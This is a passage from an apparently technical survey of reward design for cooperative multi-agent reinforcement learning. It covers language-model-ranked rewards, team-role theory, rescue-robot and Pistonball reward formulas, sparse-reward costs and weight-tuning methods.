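Lin and colleagues trained a separate scoring network for each robot, using 2,000 state pairs per robot. The agents in Two-Switch could share a network because they had the same job. In the rescue team, a step toward a blocked doorway is progress for the rubble robot but may be useless for the medical robot, so rankings made for one robot cannot be used to train the other's network. A team with five kinds of robot would need five sets of rankings. Separate functions can sometimes use the same formula. Rubio and colleagues used one formula for all their planetary explorers, which checked whether a target needed any of the robot's skills.

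The robots trained for 210,000 steps with each of three random seeds. Teams reached the optimal return whether the rankings came from GPT-4o, either Llama model or a hand-written rule. They learned much faster than teams with the default rewards, which tended not to reach a high return within the 210,000 steps. Even the rankings from Llama 3.1 8B were good enough, although they had produced no useful policy in Two-Switch. This is probably because the prompt for the rescue task states which rubble blocks which passage, so the model has less to infer.

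The hand-written rule, meant to approximate the correct ranking, always sent the medical robot to the accessible victim first and the rubble robot to the blocking pieces first. Teams learned slightly more slowly from this rule than from GPT-4o's rankings. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, when a rubble robot that is still wandering may come across the harmless piece before it has cleared the blocking ones. Removing it immediately is quicker than coming back later, but counts as a mistake under the rule. The top row of the table shows such a case, with the harmless piece one step away and a short corridor. The compressed Llama 3.1 70B could make similar errors.

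The effect is small, and teams trained with the rule still reached the optimum. But the rule's writers knew the task in detail and only had to decide which of two states was better, without choosing any amounts. Even so, their answer was slightly wrong for a team that is still learning, though it was right for one that already works well.

Lin and colleagues plotted the medical robot's reward at each step of one episode under GPT-4o's rankings. The robot received positive rewards for healing victims, and also for turning or moving toward the right target at steps 3 and 11, where the hand-written reward would have been zero. Its reward was negative at steps 10 and 14 because the rubble robot had made significant progress while the medical robot did nothing special. Lin and colleagues see this as a safeguard against lazy agents. However, a robot can also lose points because its partner succeeded,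 which is a weakness in a reward that should reflect the robot's own actions.

The experiment does not show how much of the default rewards' failure came from rewarding the wrong behaviour. Lin and colleagues measured every team by the hand-written points minus the time penalty. A team that finishes earns all the points whatever order it works in, so only the time penalty separates a good order from a bad one. Teams with low returns had probably not learned to finish reliably, and rare rewards alone could explain that. The comparison did not include a hand-written reward that gave extra points for clearing rubble that blocked the way, or for moving toward it. Such a reward would have helped to separate the two explanations.

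### When a team's goal calls for different roles

In Victim-Rubble, the robots' roles are determined by their abilities. Balch's soccer robots were identical, yet they won only when they took on different roles. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out which team rewards make it worthwhile for equally able robots to behave differently.

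In their model, each robot has one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. Let $r_{ij}$ be the effort that robot i puts into task j. A function T turns the efforts on one task into a score for that task, and a function U combines the task scores into the team reward. For two robots and two tasks,

$$R = U\big(T(r_{11}, r_{21}),\; T(r_{12}, r_{22})\big).$$

The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward the team can get when its robots may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it in the same way:

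$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

Whether there is a gain depends on the curvature of T and U. For a fixed total effort, a function is *Schur-convex* if its value never falls when the effort becomes more uneven, and *Schur-concave* if its value never falls when the effort becomes more even.

Suppose two medical robots have two victims to treat. They can each split their time evenly between the victims, or they can treat one victim each. Each victim gets one unit of effort either way, but the score can differ.

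| Score for one victim | Both robots split their time | One robot per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared efforts (convex) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of the efforts | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the square roots (concave) | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 | 1 |

Squares would suit a job in which half the effort achieves less than half the result, perhaps because each robot loses time getting started. Square roots would suit one where the first minutes of work achieve most of the result.

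Amir and colleagues prove that if T is Schur-concave, letting the robots behave differently never gives the team an advantage, whatever U is. If T is strictly Schur-convex and U rises with every task score, behaving differently gives an advantage, except that there may be no gain if the best plans for identical behaviour all send every robot to the same task.

The squared efforts show why the exception is needed. If the team reward is the sum of the two victims' scores, the robots earn 1 + 1 = 2 whether they both treat the same victim or take one each, so splitting up gains nothing, even though the first plan abandons a victim. If the team reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the two scores, neglecting a victim lowers the reward more. Any plan in which both robots behave identically then earns √2, or about 1.41, while one robot per victim still earns 2. Separate roles therefore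 help most clearly when each task benefits from concentrated effort and the team reward favours balance between tasks.

In an extreme case that is easier to recognise in practice, a task's score is the largest effort that any robot puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two task scores. This describes a team in which one robot is enough for each victim but no victim may be left out. Robots that behave identically can earn at most 0.5 and specialists earn 1, so specialising gains 0.5. Amir and colleagues measured a gain of 0.504 when they trained pairs of agents on this game.

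They also tested the idea in simulations with movement, comparing teams whose agents had separate networks with teams whose agents shared one. In a game of tag, two agents chased two others around obstacles. When the team reward required both targets to be caught, teams with separate networks earned 3.47 points more on average than teams with a shared network. When one capture was enough, they earned 0.30 points less. In a football drill, one agent had to attend to the ball and the other to an opponent. A reward that required both gave separate networks an advantage of 1.76, even though it was only part of the total reward.

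Agents with separate networks, however, do not learn from one another's experience. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, where the reward was highest if all of them chose the same task, agents with separate networks ended an average of 0.75 points behind those with a shared network. Agents with a shared network can still take on different roles if they can see enough to tell their situations apart. In a task with two goals to cover, separate networks had less of an advantage when the agents could sense each other from farther away.

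The theorem helps a designer check a team reward, but not decide how to reward each robot or predict whether a particular learning method will find the best division of work. It also assumes that the robots are interchangeable. Amir and colleagues note that when robots have different abilities, different behaviour is often trivially necessary. In the rescue team, the rubble robot and the medical robot clearly should do different things, and the difficulty is deciding how much each job is worth relative to the other.

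### Paying for work that only helps others

Clearing a corridor is valuable only because another robot then uses it. *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks in which one robot's work enables another's in this way, and the reward for that work differs between them.

In the search task, a quadrotor and a ground robot must find and collect all the targets in an arena. The quadrotor can see farther and builds a map, but only the ground robot can collect targets. Both robots receive 10 points for each target collected and 100 points when none are left, and both lose 0.1 points per step. The quadrotor earns nothing for discovering a target. Its work increases its reward only if it helps the ground robot finish sooner, so the designers did not have to decide how many points a discovery should earn.

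Sebastián and colleagues calculate a learning signal for each robot, but the signals are identical because the robots share one reward and one critic. They also describe an optional shaping term that rewards the team for shortening the remaining route through the targets discovered so far. This term could briefly penalise a useful discovery. Suppose the ground robot is 0.5 metres from the only known target when the quadrotor spots another 0.4 metres beyond it. The remaining route grows from 0.5 to 0.9 metres, so the shaping reward is negative. The team recovers this loss as the ground robot covers the extra distance.

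With this reward, the learned policy performed about as well as the best planning methods, and the physical robots succeeded in all eight runs. But a hand-built model of the robots and their surroundings proposed several directions, and the policy only chose among them and adjusted how strongly to follow them, so it did not have to learn how to move. When four types of neural network learned motor commands directly, they all scored close to zero. A simple rule that followed the strongest proposed direction was near the optimum. Like Balch's ready-made behaviours, the model contained much of the solution, so the policy had less to learn from the reward.

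The second task adds a direct reward for helping teammates. Several identical ground robots have to get through a door that is open only while one of them stands on a pressure plate. There is one plate on each side of the door, so one robot must hold the first plate while the others go through, and another must then hold the second so that the first robot can follow. A robot standing on a plate makes no progress toward the goal, so the designers added 0.5 points per step for holding one. The whole team receives this reward, along with 10 points for each robot that reaches the goal, 20 points when all of them are there, and a penalty of 0.01 points per step.

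Holding a plate for 20 steps thus earns as much as one arrival. To keep robots from standing on plates that no longer matter, the program tracks the stage of the task and rewards only holding the plate needed at that stage. The team can still collect reward by staying in one stage, because the stage does not change until the other robots have gone through the door. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, one robot that holds the first plate for a full 400-step episode earns the team about 49 points. Three robots that reached the goal immediately would earn 50, and in practice they would earn less because they need time to get there. The trained policy evidently did not settle into holding the first plate, since the physical robots succeeded in all four runs. But the designers had to work out the correct sequence of roles and write it into the reward, which a team reward is supposed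 to make unnecessary.

### Setting an exchange rate

When a reward covers two kinds of work, the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *PA-SaR*, where robots in simulated buildings search for victims, avoid fire and lead people to an exit. The table compares the reward for *PA-SaR*'s learned exploration policy with the rewards for Sebastián and colleagues' two tasks.

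| Task | Who receives the reward | Reward for the final result | Reward for work along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor and ground robot | Both robots | 100 for collecting all targets | 10 per target collected; nothing specifically for discovering one |
| Pressure plates | All robots | 20 when all robots are at the goal | 10 per arrival; 0.5 per step for holding the right plate |
| Exploring a burning building | One robot in the tests | 50 for detecting every victim | 10 per victim detected; up to 50 for area covered by the end |

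The exploration reward also contains a shaping term for area covered and several penalties. Dimša and colleagues first penalised exposure to fire and dangerous terrain directly, and the robot became inactive. They then removed those penalties and added a reward for each first visit to a cell and a penalty for running out of time. The time penalty was the same whether the robot had explored half the building or almost none of it, so they replaced it with a reward for the area covered.

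In the final version, the robot loses 0.1 points for hitting a wall and 1 point for bumping into a victim. The trained robot averaged 118 collisions per test episode. If all of them were with walls, it would have lost about 12 points, only slightly more than it earned for detecting one victim. To prevent collisions, the designers added a program, separate from the reward, that checks each move and replaces those that look unsafe. Collisions with walls and victims fell to zero. The share of episodes in which the robot detected every victim also fell, from 43 to 30 percent, but recovered to 40 percent when a planner took over after long periods without progress. With a hard limit like this, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for collisions, but the limit can still interfere with the search.

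For teams, Dimša and colleagues use a central program that assigns jobs by auction. Its score for giving robot r a task of type τ is

$$U = B^{\tau} C_r^{\tau} - \text{distance} - \text{overlap}.$$

Here $C_r^{\tau}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how suitable the robot is for that type of task. The overlap term discourages sending robots to places that others are already exploring. The base value $B^{\tau}$ is 100 for exploring and 10,000 for rescuing. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, no distance can exceed about 70, so the large rescue value works mainly as a fixed priority, and a robot fully capable of both jobs will practically always go to a reachable victim before it explores.

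Dimša and colleagues tested the auction on 100 maps with ten victims each, using three robots that could only explore and one that could also rescue. This team explored faster and spread out more than a team with no central program, but it rescued fewer people, an average of 2.21 instead of 2.83. They did not isolate the cause. One likely factor is that a single robot had to do all the rescuing. Another is that victims found by the explorers did not enter the auction, because only the rescue robot's own sightings created rescue tasks.

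The team covered more area but made fewer rescues, which shows a danger in rewarding explorers for the area they cover. These robots relied on planners, so the result does not show what a learning team would do. The researchers suggest that the auction should take the rescuer's workload into account.

The value of another rescuer also depends on how many the team already has. In a separate test, Dimša and colleagues varied the number of robots able to rescue from zero to eight. Their fitted curve predicts that the first pair would add 0.76 rescues, the second 0.51, the third 0.26 and the fourth 0.01. A weighting of searching against rescuing that suits a team with two rescuers would therefore overvalue another rescuer in a team that already has six.

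## Can a local reward be tuned to match the physics? The Pistonball task

The robots in the burning building had different jobs, so their designers had to weigh exploring against rescuing. Pistonball has identical agents and a single goal, which should make an individual reward easier to write. A row of pistons forms the floor of a long box, and a ball starts near the right wall. The pistons move only up and down, and together they have to roll the ball to the left wall. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *PettingZoo* as part of a software library of multi-agent environments. They intended it to require coordination and indirect communication, because each piston sees only part of the screen.

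### How the pistons move the ball

The standard version has 20 pistons, each 40 pixels wide, and a ball 80 pixels across. In each round, every piston can rise or fall by up to 4 pixels, within a total range of 64 pixels. A piston that rises under the right side of the ball pushes it left, while a high piston to the left of the ball blocks it. The pistons therefore need to form a slope that moves with the ball, low in front of it and high behind it.

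Pistons do some of this work before the ball arrives. A piston at full height needs 16 rounds to reach the bottom, but it sees only the space above itself and its two neighbours. At any moment, about five of the 20 pistons can see part of the ball. *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (2022), which uses a five-piston version, adds that the ball is elastic and has momentum, and that three pistons can be under it at once.

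### The weight called local_ratio

PettingZoo's original reward had a local part for pistons near the ball and a global part for all of them. A weight called `local_ratio`, written here as w, set the balance. If the ball moves Δ pixels to the left during a round and started d pixels from the wall, the global part is

$$G = \frac{100\,\Delta}{d} - 0.1,$$

where 0.1 is a penalty for time. Piston i receives

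$$R_i = \begin{cases} w \times 0.5\,\Delta + (1 - w)\,G & \text{if it is near the ball} \\ (1 - w)\,G & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At w = 0, every piston receives the same team reward. At w = 1, only the pistons near the ball receive anything.

In December 2022, the documentation page for PettingZoo's *Pistonball* said that the balance between local and global rewards appeared to be "critical to learning this environment" and that users could therefore adjust it. But the page's list of settings left out `local_ratio`, which controls that balance. The documentation still had this contradiction in August 2023. The omission was unusual for a library whose creators wanted users to be able to change every sensible setting, including the structure of the reward.

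The source code resolves the contradiction. PettingZoo sets `local_ratio` to 0, so the program still calculates the local reward but then multiplies it by zero. Next to this setting, a developer commented that "this was a bad idea" and that someone should eventually remove the logic behind it, but gave no reason for the change.

PettingZoo's *Release Notes* list an update to the Pistonball documentation in the April 22, 2025 version. The current PettingZoo page describes one reward for all pistons. In its example, the ball started 300 pixels from the wall and moves 5 pixels closer in one round, so each piston receives 100 × 5/300, or about 1.7, minus the time penalty.

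The old description had already spread by then. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (February 2025) gives the formula with `local_ratio` and states that pistons under the ball receive a local reward. If its experiments used code that fixed the local reward's weight at 0, the pistons learned from the team reward alone.

### One weight, different team sizes

The formula has a scaling problem. A pixel of movement is always worth 0.5 in the local part but 100/d in the global part, and d depends on the number of pistons. Before weighting, a pixel is therefore worth d/200 times as much in the local part as in the global part. The table uses the average starting distances from the code.

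| | 5 pistons | 10 pistons | 20 pistons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance in pixels | 90 | 290 | 690 |
| Global part per pixel | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Local part per pixel, relative to the global part | 0.45 times | 1.45 times | 3.45 times |
| Local share of a near piston's movement reward at w = 0.2 | 10 percent | 27 percent | 46 percent |
| Weight that gives a local share of 46 percent | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

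A designer who found a good weight with 20 pistons would thus have to more than triple it to keep the same balance with five. Even with a fixed team size, the balance changes between episodes because the ball's starting point varies by up to 30 pixels either way. With five pistons, the starting distance ranges from 60 to 120 pixels, so the relative value of the local part can double. With 20 pistons, that value varies by less than a tenth.

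Suppose the ball rolls 7 pixels to the right, away from the goal. The next table gives the reward for one piston near the ball and one far from it.

| | Near, 20 pistons | Far, 20 pistons | Near, 5 pistons | Far, 5 pistons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −7.88 | −7.88 |
| w = 0.2 | −1.59 | −0.89 | −7.00 | −6.30 |

Raising the weight to 0.2 makes the near piston's penalty 79 percent larger than the far piston's in a team of 20, but only 11 percent larger in a team of five. It also increases the near piston's penalty in the larger team and reduces it in the smaller one.

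Team size affects the time penalty too. The program advances the physics by a twentieth of a second after each piston moves, so a round lasts one simulated second with 20 pistons and a quarter of a second with five. A penalty of 0.1 per round is therefore four times as large per simulated second for the smaller team.

A designer could fix the difference in scale by dividing the local part by the starting distance as well. The weight would then mean the same thing for any number of pistons, but the designer would still have to choose its value. It is harder to decide which pistons should receive the local part.

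### Being near the ball is not the same as moving it

According to the old documentation, a piston was near the ball if it was directly below any part of the ball. The code instead finds the piston closest to the ball's left edge and rewards that piston and its neighbours on both sides. For about five in eight positions of the ball, this includes a piston just to the left that the ball has not reached and leaves out the one under the ball's right edge. The omitted piston is often in a good position to push the ball left.

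Correcting this rule would still not show which piston moved the ball. All the nearby pistons receive the same local reward, even if one pushed the ball, another stayed still and a third got in the way. The code also selects these pistons by the ball's position at the end of the round. A ball rolling at 100 pixels per second passes two and a half pistons in a one-second round, so the piston that pushed it may no longer be near enough to receive the reward.

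Because the ball has momentum, a piston's action can affect its motion for several rounds. After a strong push, the ball can keep rolling over pistons that have done nothing, and each of them earns a local reward as the ball passes. If the ball then hits a piston that has been too high for ten rounds and bounces back, the local penalty goes to whichever pistons are near where the ball ends up.

Some of the ball's movement doesn't come from the pistons' choices. The ball can start with a random spin of up to three turns per second in either direction. On a level floor with every piston still, friction would turn the fastest spin into a roll of about 250 pixels per second. The pistons also start at random heights, so the floor may slope either way before any of them moves.

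The local reward can even favour a piston that is not touching the ball. Suppose the ball rolls 7 pixels left and then 7 pixels back, and its left edge crosses the line at which the code switches to a different set of three pistons. The set includes a piston just left of the ball only for the leftward roll, and the piston under the ball's right edge only for the return. With 20 pistons and a weight of 0.2, the totals over the two rounds are as follows.

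| Piston | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Just left of the ball, not under it | +0.54 |
| Under the left or middle part of the ball | −0.16 |
| Under the right edge of the ball | −0.86 |
| Any piston farther away | −0.16 |

The ball ends where it started, so the team has only lost time. One piston still gains reward, although it can hardly have caused either movement, and another loses more than the rest. The movement part of the team reward avoids these uneven results, because a roll to the left and an equal roll back cancel out for every piston. This part adds up to 100 over a whole run that ends at the wall, whatever route the ball took.

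The team reward also needed a correction for the physics. In early versions, imprecision in the physics engine could let the ball sink into the left wall, which earned the pistons extra reward. PettingZoo's developers fixed this in the fifth revision of the task.

### Two ways to refine the reward

*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) uses Pistonball with a different hand-written reward. A piston receives a reward or penalty only if some part of the ball is above it or was one step earlier. The penalty for the ball moving right is twice the reward for the same movement to the left. If the ball stays in one place for more than three steps, the pistons below it receive an additional penalty.

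Under these rules, rocking the ball back and forth loses reward. But the double penalty can discourage a useful detour. If the ball has to roll back 10 pixels before it can roll forward 30, pistons under it the whole time earn only 30 − 20 = 10 units, although the ball has gained 20 pixels. The reward still goes to every piston under the ball, whether or not that piston moved. Each refinement fixes one problem but gives the designer another number to choose, such as the size of the penalty or the three-step limit.

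A difference reward would measure more directly what each piston caused. Because Pistonball is a simulation, a program could save the state before each round and rerun it with one piston held still. Suppose the ball rolled 7 pixels left, but would have rolled 2 pixels right if the piston behind it had not risen. That piston's contribution is 9 pixels, which is worth a reward of 1.30 with 20 pistons. A piston that stayed still gets exactly zero, even if the ball rolled over it.

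This calculation would require 20 extra simulations per round. It would also miss delayed effects, such as a push that helps the ball get past a high piston two rounds later. The program could run each simulation for longer, but it would then have to assume how the other pistons respond.

### LCA with five pistons

Lin and colleagues argue that Pistonball has no straightforward individual reward without extensive tuning. They therefore used a five-piston version to test LCA, which learns a reward from a language model's rankings. The pistons shared one scoring network, trained on 1,000 pairs of states. The researchers then trained the pistons for 18,000 steps with each of three random seeds.

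Teams learned the optimal policy with rankings from either Llama model or from a hand-written rule, so a language model was again not strictly necessary. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics, and teams trained on its rankings learned more slowly, though some of their policies were useful. GPT-4o had done better than the Llama models in Two-Switch, so a language model that ranks well in one task may rank less well in another. Asking the compressed Llama model twice about each pair made little difference here, because teams already learned quickly from its single answers.

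MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, all trained on the team reward, failed to learn the task within the same 18,000 steps. That is short for Pistonball, only 144 full-length episodes at the standard limit of 125 rounds per episode. *RLlib*, a PPO tutorial from PettingZoo, sets its limit at 5 million steps. That limit doesn't show how much training PPO needs, and the two set-ups may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a failure after 18,000 steps is weak evidence about what agents can eventually learn from a team reward.

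The team reward in this experiment was also much sparser than PettingZoo's. As Lin and colleagues describe it, every piston receives 1 when the ball reaches the left wall and loses 0.1 at each step. Five pistons that move the ball halfway to the wall earn 50 points for the movement under PettingZoo's current reward, but nothing under the sparser one. If episodes last 125 steps, every unsuccessful one returns −12.5, whether the ball almost reached the wall or never left its starting place. The reward therefore didn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones until the ball first reached the wall.

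This also weakens Lin and colleagues' objection that a team reward penalises all the pistons when the ball moves right, even those that acted correctly. The objection holds for PettingZoo's current reward, under which each of five pistons loses 7.88 points when the ball rolls 7 pixels to the right. But under the less dense reward that Lin and colleagues say they used, each piston loses 0.1 points per step whichever way the ball moves.

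Unlike the tests in Two-Switch and Victim-Rubble, the Pistonball test did not include a hand-written individual reward. PettingZoo's old local reward, tested at several values of `local_ratio`, would have been a natural choice. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that LCA is better than a sparse team reward over a short period of training, but not that it is better than a tuned local reward.

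LCA does avoid one fault of the old local reward. It gives nothing for standing still, so a piston cannot earn a reward just because the ball rolls over it. But a piston also earns nothing when staying still is the right choice, for example when it is already low enough to let the ball pass. Lin and colleagues say their reward singles out the piston responsible for a wrong movement. They measured how well the teams performed but did not report which pistons gained or lost reward in particular rounds, although they had reported this for the medical robot in Victim-Rubble.

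### MARS-RA with ten pistons

The Pistonball test in *MARS-RA* is a better comparison in one respect, because every method learned from PettingZoo's dense team reward. *MARS-RA* adds a shaping reward based on a language model's comparisons between agents. The researchers trained teams of ten pistons for 1 million steps, with ten random seeds. *MARS-RA* achieved higher returns than every other method, including MAPPO with the team reward alone. This suggests that information about individual pistons can help even when the team reward already responds to every movement of the ball.

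Two of the other methods, SAMA and V-GEPF, also use language models, but they divide a task into subgoals or choose among ready-made skills. Their results were modest, and the researchers suggest that Pistonball is too simple for such methods to help much. None of the teams learned from a local reward like PettingZoo's, so this experiment does not test hand-written individual rewards either.

It is also unclear how well the language model identified the pistons that moved the ball. In the standard version of the task, about half of a team of ten pistons have no part of the ball in view at any moment, and a single image does not show how fast the ball is moving. A model that compares two such images might favour the piston closer to the ball, much as `local_ratio` did. The researchers measured the accuracy of the comparisons on their robot tasks, but not on Pistonball. Comparing every pair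 of ten pistons in both orders also takes 90 comparisons per decision, against 12 for a team of four.

The weight of the shaping reward has the same problem of scale as `local_ratio`, so a range that works on the robot tasks may not suit Pistonball. On the robot tasks, where success earns 1 point, *MARS-RA* worked about equally well with weights from 0.1 to 1. In Pistonball, moving the ball to the wall earns 100. At a weight of 1, a piston whose share of the credit rises from 0.1 to 0.3 receives an extra 0.197. If the ball rolls 7 pixels left in the same round, each of ten pistons receives a team reward of 2.31.

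### Keeping the parts separate

MOMAland, a library of tasks in which agents have several objectives, includes a version of Pistonball that keeps the parts of the reward separate. After each round, a piston receives one number for the global reward, one for the local reward and one for the time penalty. Researchers can therefore study the local reward again without changing PettingZoo's code.

The three numbers still have very different scales. MOMAland lists a range of −60 to 60 for the local part and −87,900 to 100 for the global part. The formula would give −87,900 if the ball started one pixel from the left wall and rolled 879 pixels to the right. Such a roll is impossible in practice, but each pixel of movement does change the global part more when the ball starts closer to the wall. A designer who wants a single policy must decide how much each part should count, or train several policies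 with different weights and choose the one that brings the ball to the wall fastest.

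## What sparse rewards and tuning cost

Pistonball's old local reward responded to every movement of the ball, but it needed a weight, `local_ratio`, that its developers ended up setting to zero. Victim-Rubble's individual reward was one point per finished job, which needs no weights, but an untrained robot may go a long time without earning a point. A sparse reward makes training longer, while a dense reward requires someone to choose an amount for every term.

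### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose an untrained robot reaches a rewarded event by chance in a fraction p of its episodes, and let T be the average number of episodes until it first does so. The robot always uses up one episode, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started:

$$T = 1 + (1 - p)\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{1}{p}.$$

An event that happens in one episode out of 1,000 takes 1,000 episodes on average to appear for the first time. After 1,000 episodes, there is still a 37 percent chance that the event has not happened, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

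A hand-written individual reward can easily be this sparse. Suppose two untrained robots in Victim-Rubble open the blocked corridor in one episode out of 50, and the medical robot happens to reach the far victim in one out of 20 of those. The robot then receives the reward for that victim in one episode out of 1,000. At 200 steps per episode, the average wait is 200,000 steps, almost as long as Lin and colleagues' whole training run of 210,000 steps. A robot's reward may be this rare only because its teammate is still learning. Once the rubble robot learns to open the corridor every time, the medical robot's average wait drops to 20 episodes.

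One success rarely changes a policy much. A robot that needs ten successes waits ten times as long as it would for one, unless the early successes make later ones more likely.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the kitchen game Overcooked, once with hand-written dense rewards and once with the soup reward alone. They did this with each of two existing methods, HSP and MEP, which prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a varied population of partners. The table shows how much the choice of reward changed the average return with partners the agents had never met.

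| Kitchen | HSP, soup reward only | HSP, dense rewards | MEP, soup reward only | MEP, dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 | 134.0 | 133.5 | 127.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 | 55.0 | 13.1 | 22.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 10.2 | 41.1 | 4.6 | 40.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 16.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.3 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Dense rewards made almost no difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone. In Coordination Ring, agents without them lost between three quarters and nine tenths of their return. Results without dense rewards also varied widely between the three random seeds. For HSP in Bothway Coordination, the standard deviation was 37, nearly as large as the average of 41.8. One would expect this if agents happened to make a delivery early in some runs but not in others. Dense rewards are not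 always enough, since MEP did badly in Counter Circuit with or without them.

### Counting the runs

The planetary explorers described earlier have a reward with six weighted terms. If a designer tries three values for each weight, such as half the first guess, the guess itself and double the guess, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations to test. With three random seeds for each, that makes 2,187 training runs. If a run takes an hour, one computer would need 91 days to finish them. If the team has two types of robot and each needs its own six weights, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations and almost 1.6 million runs, which would take about 182 years.

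There are some shortcuts. Multiplying all of a robot's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best for it, so the designer can fix one weight per robot type. That leaves 243 settings for one type and 59,049 for two. Sampling at random saves even more. With 59 random settings, the chance that at least one is among the best 5 percent is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95,$$

however many weights there are. But the best 5 percent may not be good enough if only a few settings in a thousand work. The designer also has to recognise the good setting among the 59. With three seeds each, some poor settings will look good by luck, and the more settings the designer compares, the more likely it is that the apparent winner was lucky.

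In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) added six shaping terms to Overcooked's soup reward, each with a weight from 0 to 10. They drew ten sets of weights at random for one kitchen, and three of the ten led to very poor performance throughout training.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Few designers search this systematically. Most change a weight, watch what the robots do and change it again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled observation study that imitated the way experts usually design rewards. The experts overfitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were testing with. They also typically judged how good each action was in each state, one pair at a time, which led to rewards that specified the wrong task. A learning algorithm maximises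 cumulative reward, so judgements that are sensible individually can together reward behaviour the designer didn't want.

A small invented example shows both faults. A designer gives the rubble robot 1 point for clearing a doorway, which ends the episode, and 0.1 points for each step it spends waiting beside the doorway, ready to work. Taken separately, the amounts look reasonable, since clearing is worth ten times as much as waiting. But a robot that waits forever has a return of

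$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - \gamma}.$$

This comes to 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.8, so the robot clears the doorway. At 0.99 it comes to 10, and the robot waits. A designer who tuned the reward at 0.8 would see it work every time, but a colleague who reused it at 0.99 would get a robot that never lifts a block.

Booth and colleagues note that designers take these risks because a reward that matches the true goal exactly is often too sparse to learn from. Several groups have tried to keep both the sparse reward and the hand-written one without having to weigh one against the other.

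### Letting the hand-written part fade

The simplest method, *annealing*, is common in Overcooked. The dense rewards count fully at the start and gradually fade until only the team reward is left. In its plainest form, the reward after k training steps is

$$r = r_{\text{team}} + c_k\, r_{\text{dense}}, \qquad c_k = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right),$$

where K is the step at which the dense part disappears. Early on, the robots get enough feedback to find the task. By the end they are training on the real goal, so errors in the dense weights should matter less.

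The designer now has to choose K. If the dense part disappears after 200,000 steps but the team first succeeds after 300,000, the help ends too soon. If the dense part lasts for the whole run, the robots never train on the team reward alone. Testing three values of K triples the 729 settings to 2,187, although a good schedule may make the exact weights less important.

When individual rewards are removed abruptly instead of annealed gradually, the result can depend heavily on the timing and the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on individual rewards first and then switched them to the team reward. In a hunting game, the agents gradually forgot what they had learned, because the team reward was too rare to maintain it. In simulated football, the team began to score more goals after the switch, which came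 20 million steps into a 50-million-step run.

### Evolving the weights

In an early attempt to automate the choice, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, let match results set the weights. They trained a population of 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Each agent learned from four rewards: one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, one for moving toward the ball and one for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal. Each reward $r_j$ had its own weight $\alpha_j$ and its own discount factor $\gamma_j$, so an agent maximised the expected value of

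$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_j \sum_t \gamma_j^t\, r_j(t).$$

Agents played in randomly chosen teams and were rated on their results, as chess players are. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another member of the population. If the first agent's predicted chance of winning was below 47 percent, the program gave it a copy of the other agent's network and, on average, half of the other agent's settings. The program then made small random changes to the settings to keep searching for better ones.

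The population in effect found its own schedule for annealing the reward weights. The reward for moving toward the ball quickly lost importance, and agents that had all chased the ball began to spread out. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank toward zero at first and grew again late in training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. In one test, an agent had the ball, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. An early version completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. A later version completed 76 and 56.

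This outcome is better than that of Balch's soccer team, in which a fixed local reward led every robot to play as a forward. The shaping terms in the 2019 experiment were also all individual, and none directly encouraged passing. The difference is that the team's results could reduce the influence of these terms.

The designers did not have to tune the four weights by hand, but they still chose the terms, the population size, the 47 percent threshold and the size of the random changes. The method also took a great deal of computation. Every learner in the final tournament had processed at least 50 billion frames of experience. Most importantly, the method only works if some agents get better results than others. A soccer match between two poor teams can still have a winner, but if no rescue team treats a victim, selection fails, as it would in the search for reward programs.

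### Keeping the two rewards apart

A weight is necessary only if one policy has to learn from the sum of two rewards. MERL (multi-agent evolutionary reinforcement learning), which Somdeb Majumdar, Kagan Tumer and colleagues published in 2020, uses the two rewards separately. Each agent learns skills from its own dense reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of whole teams and adds the skills the individual learners have acquired. It selects teams by the sparse team reward, so behaviour learned from an individual reward survives only if the team using it scores well.

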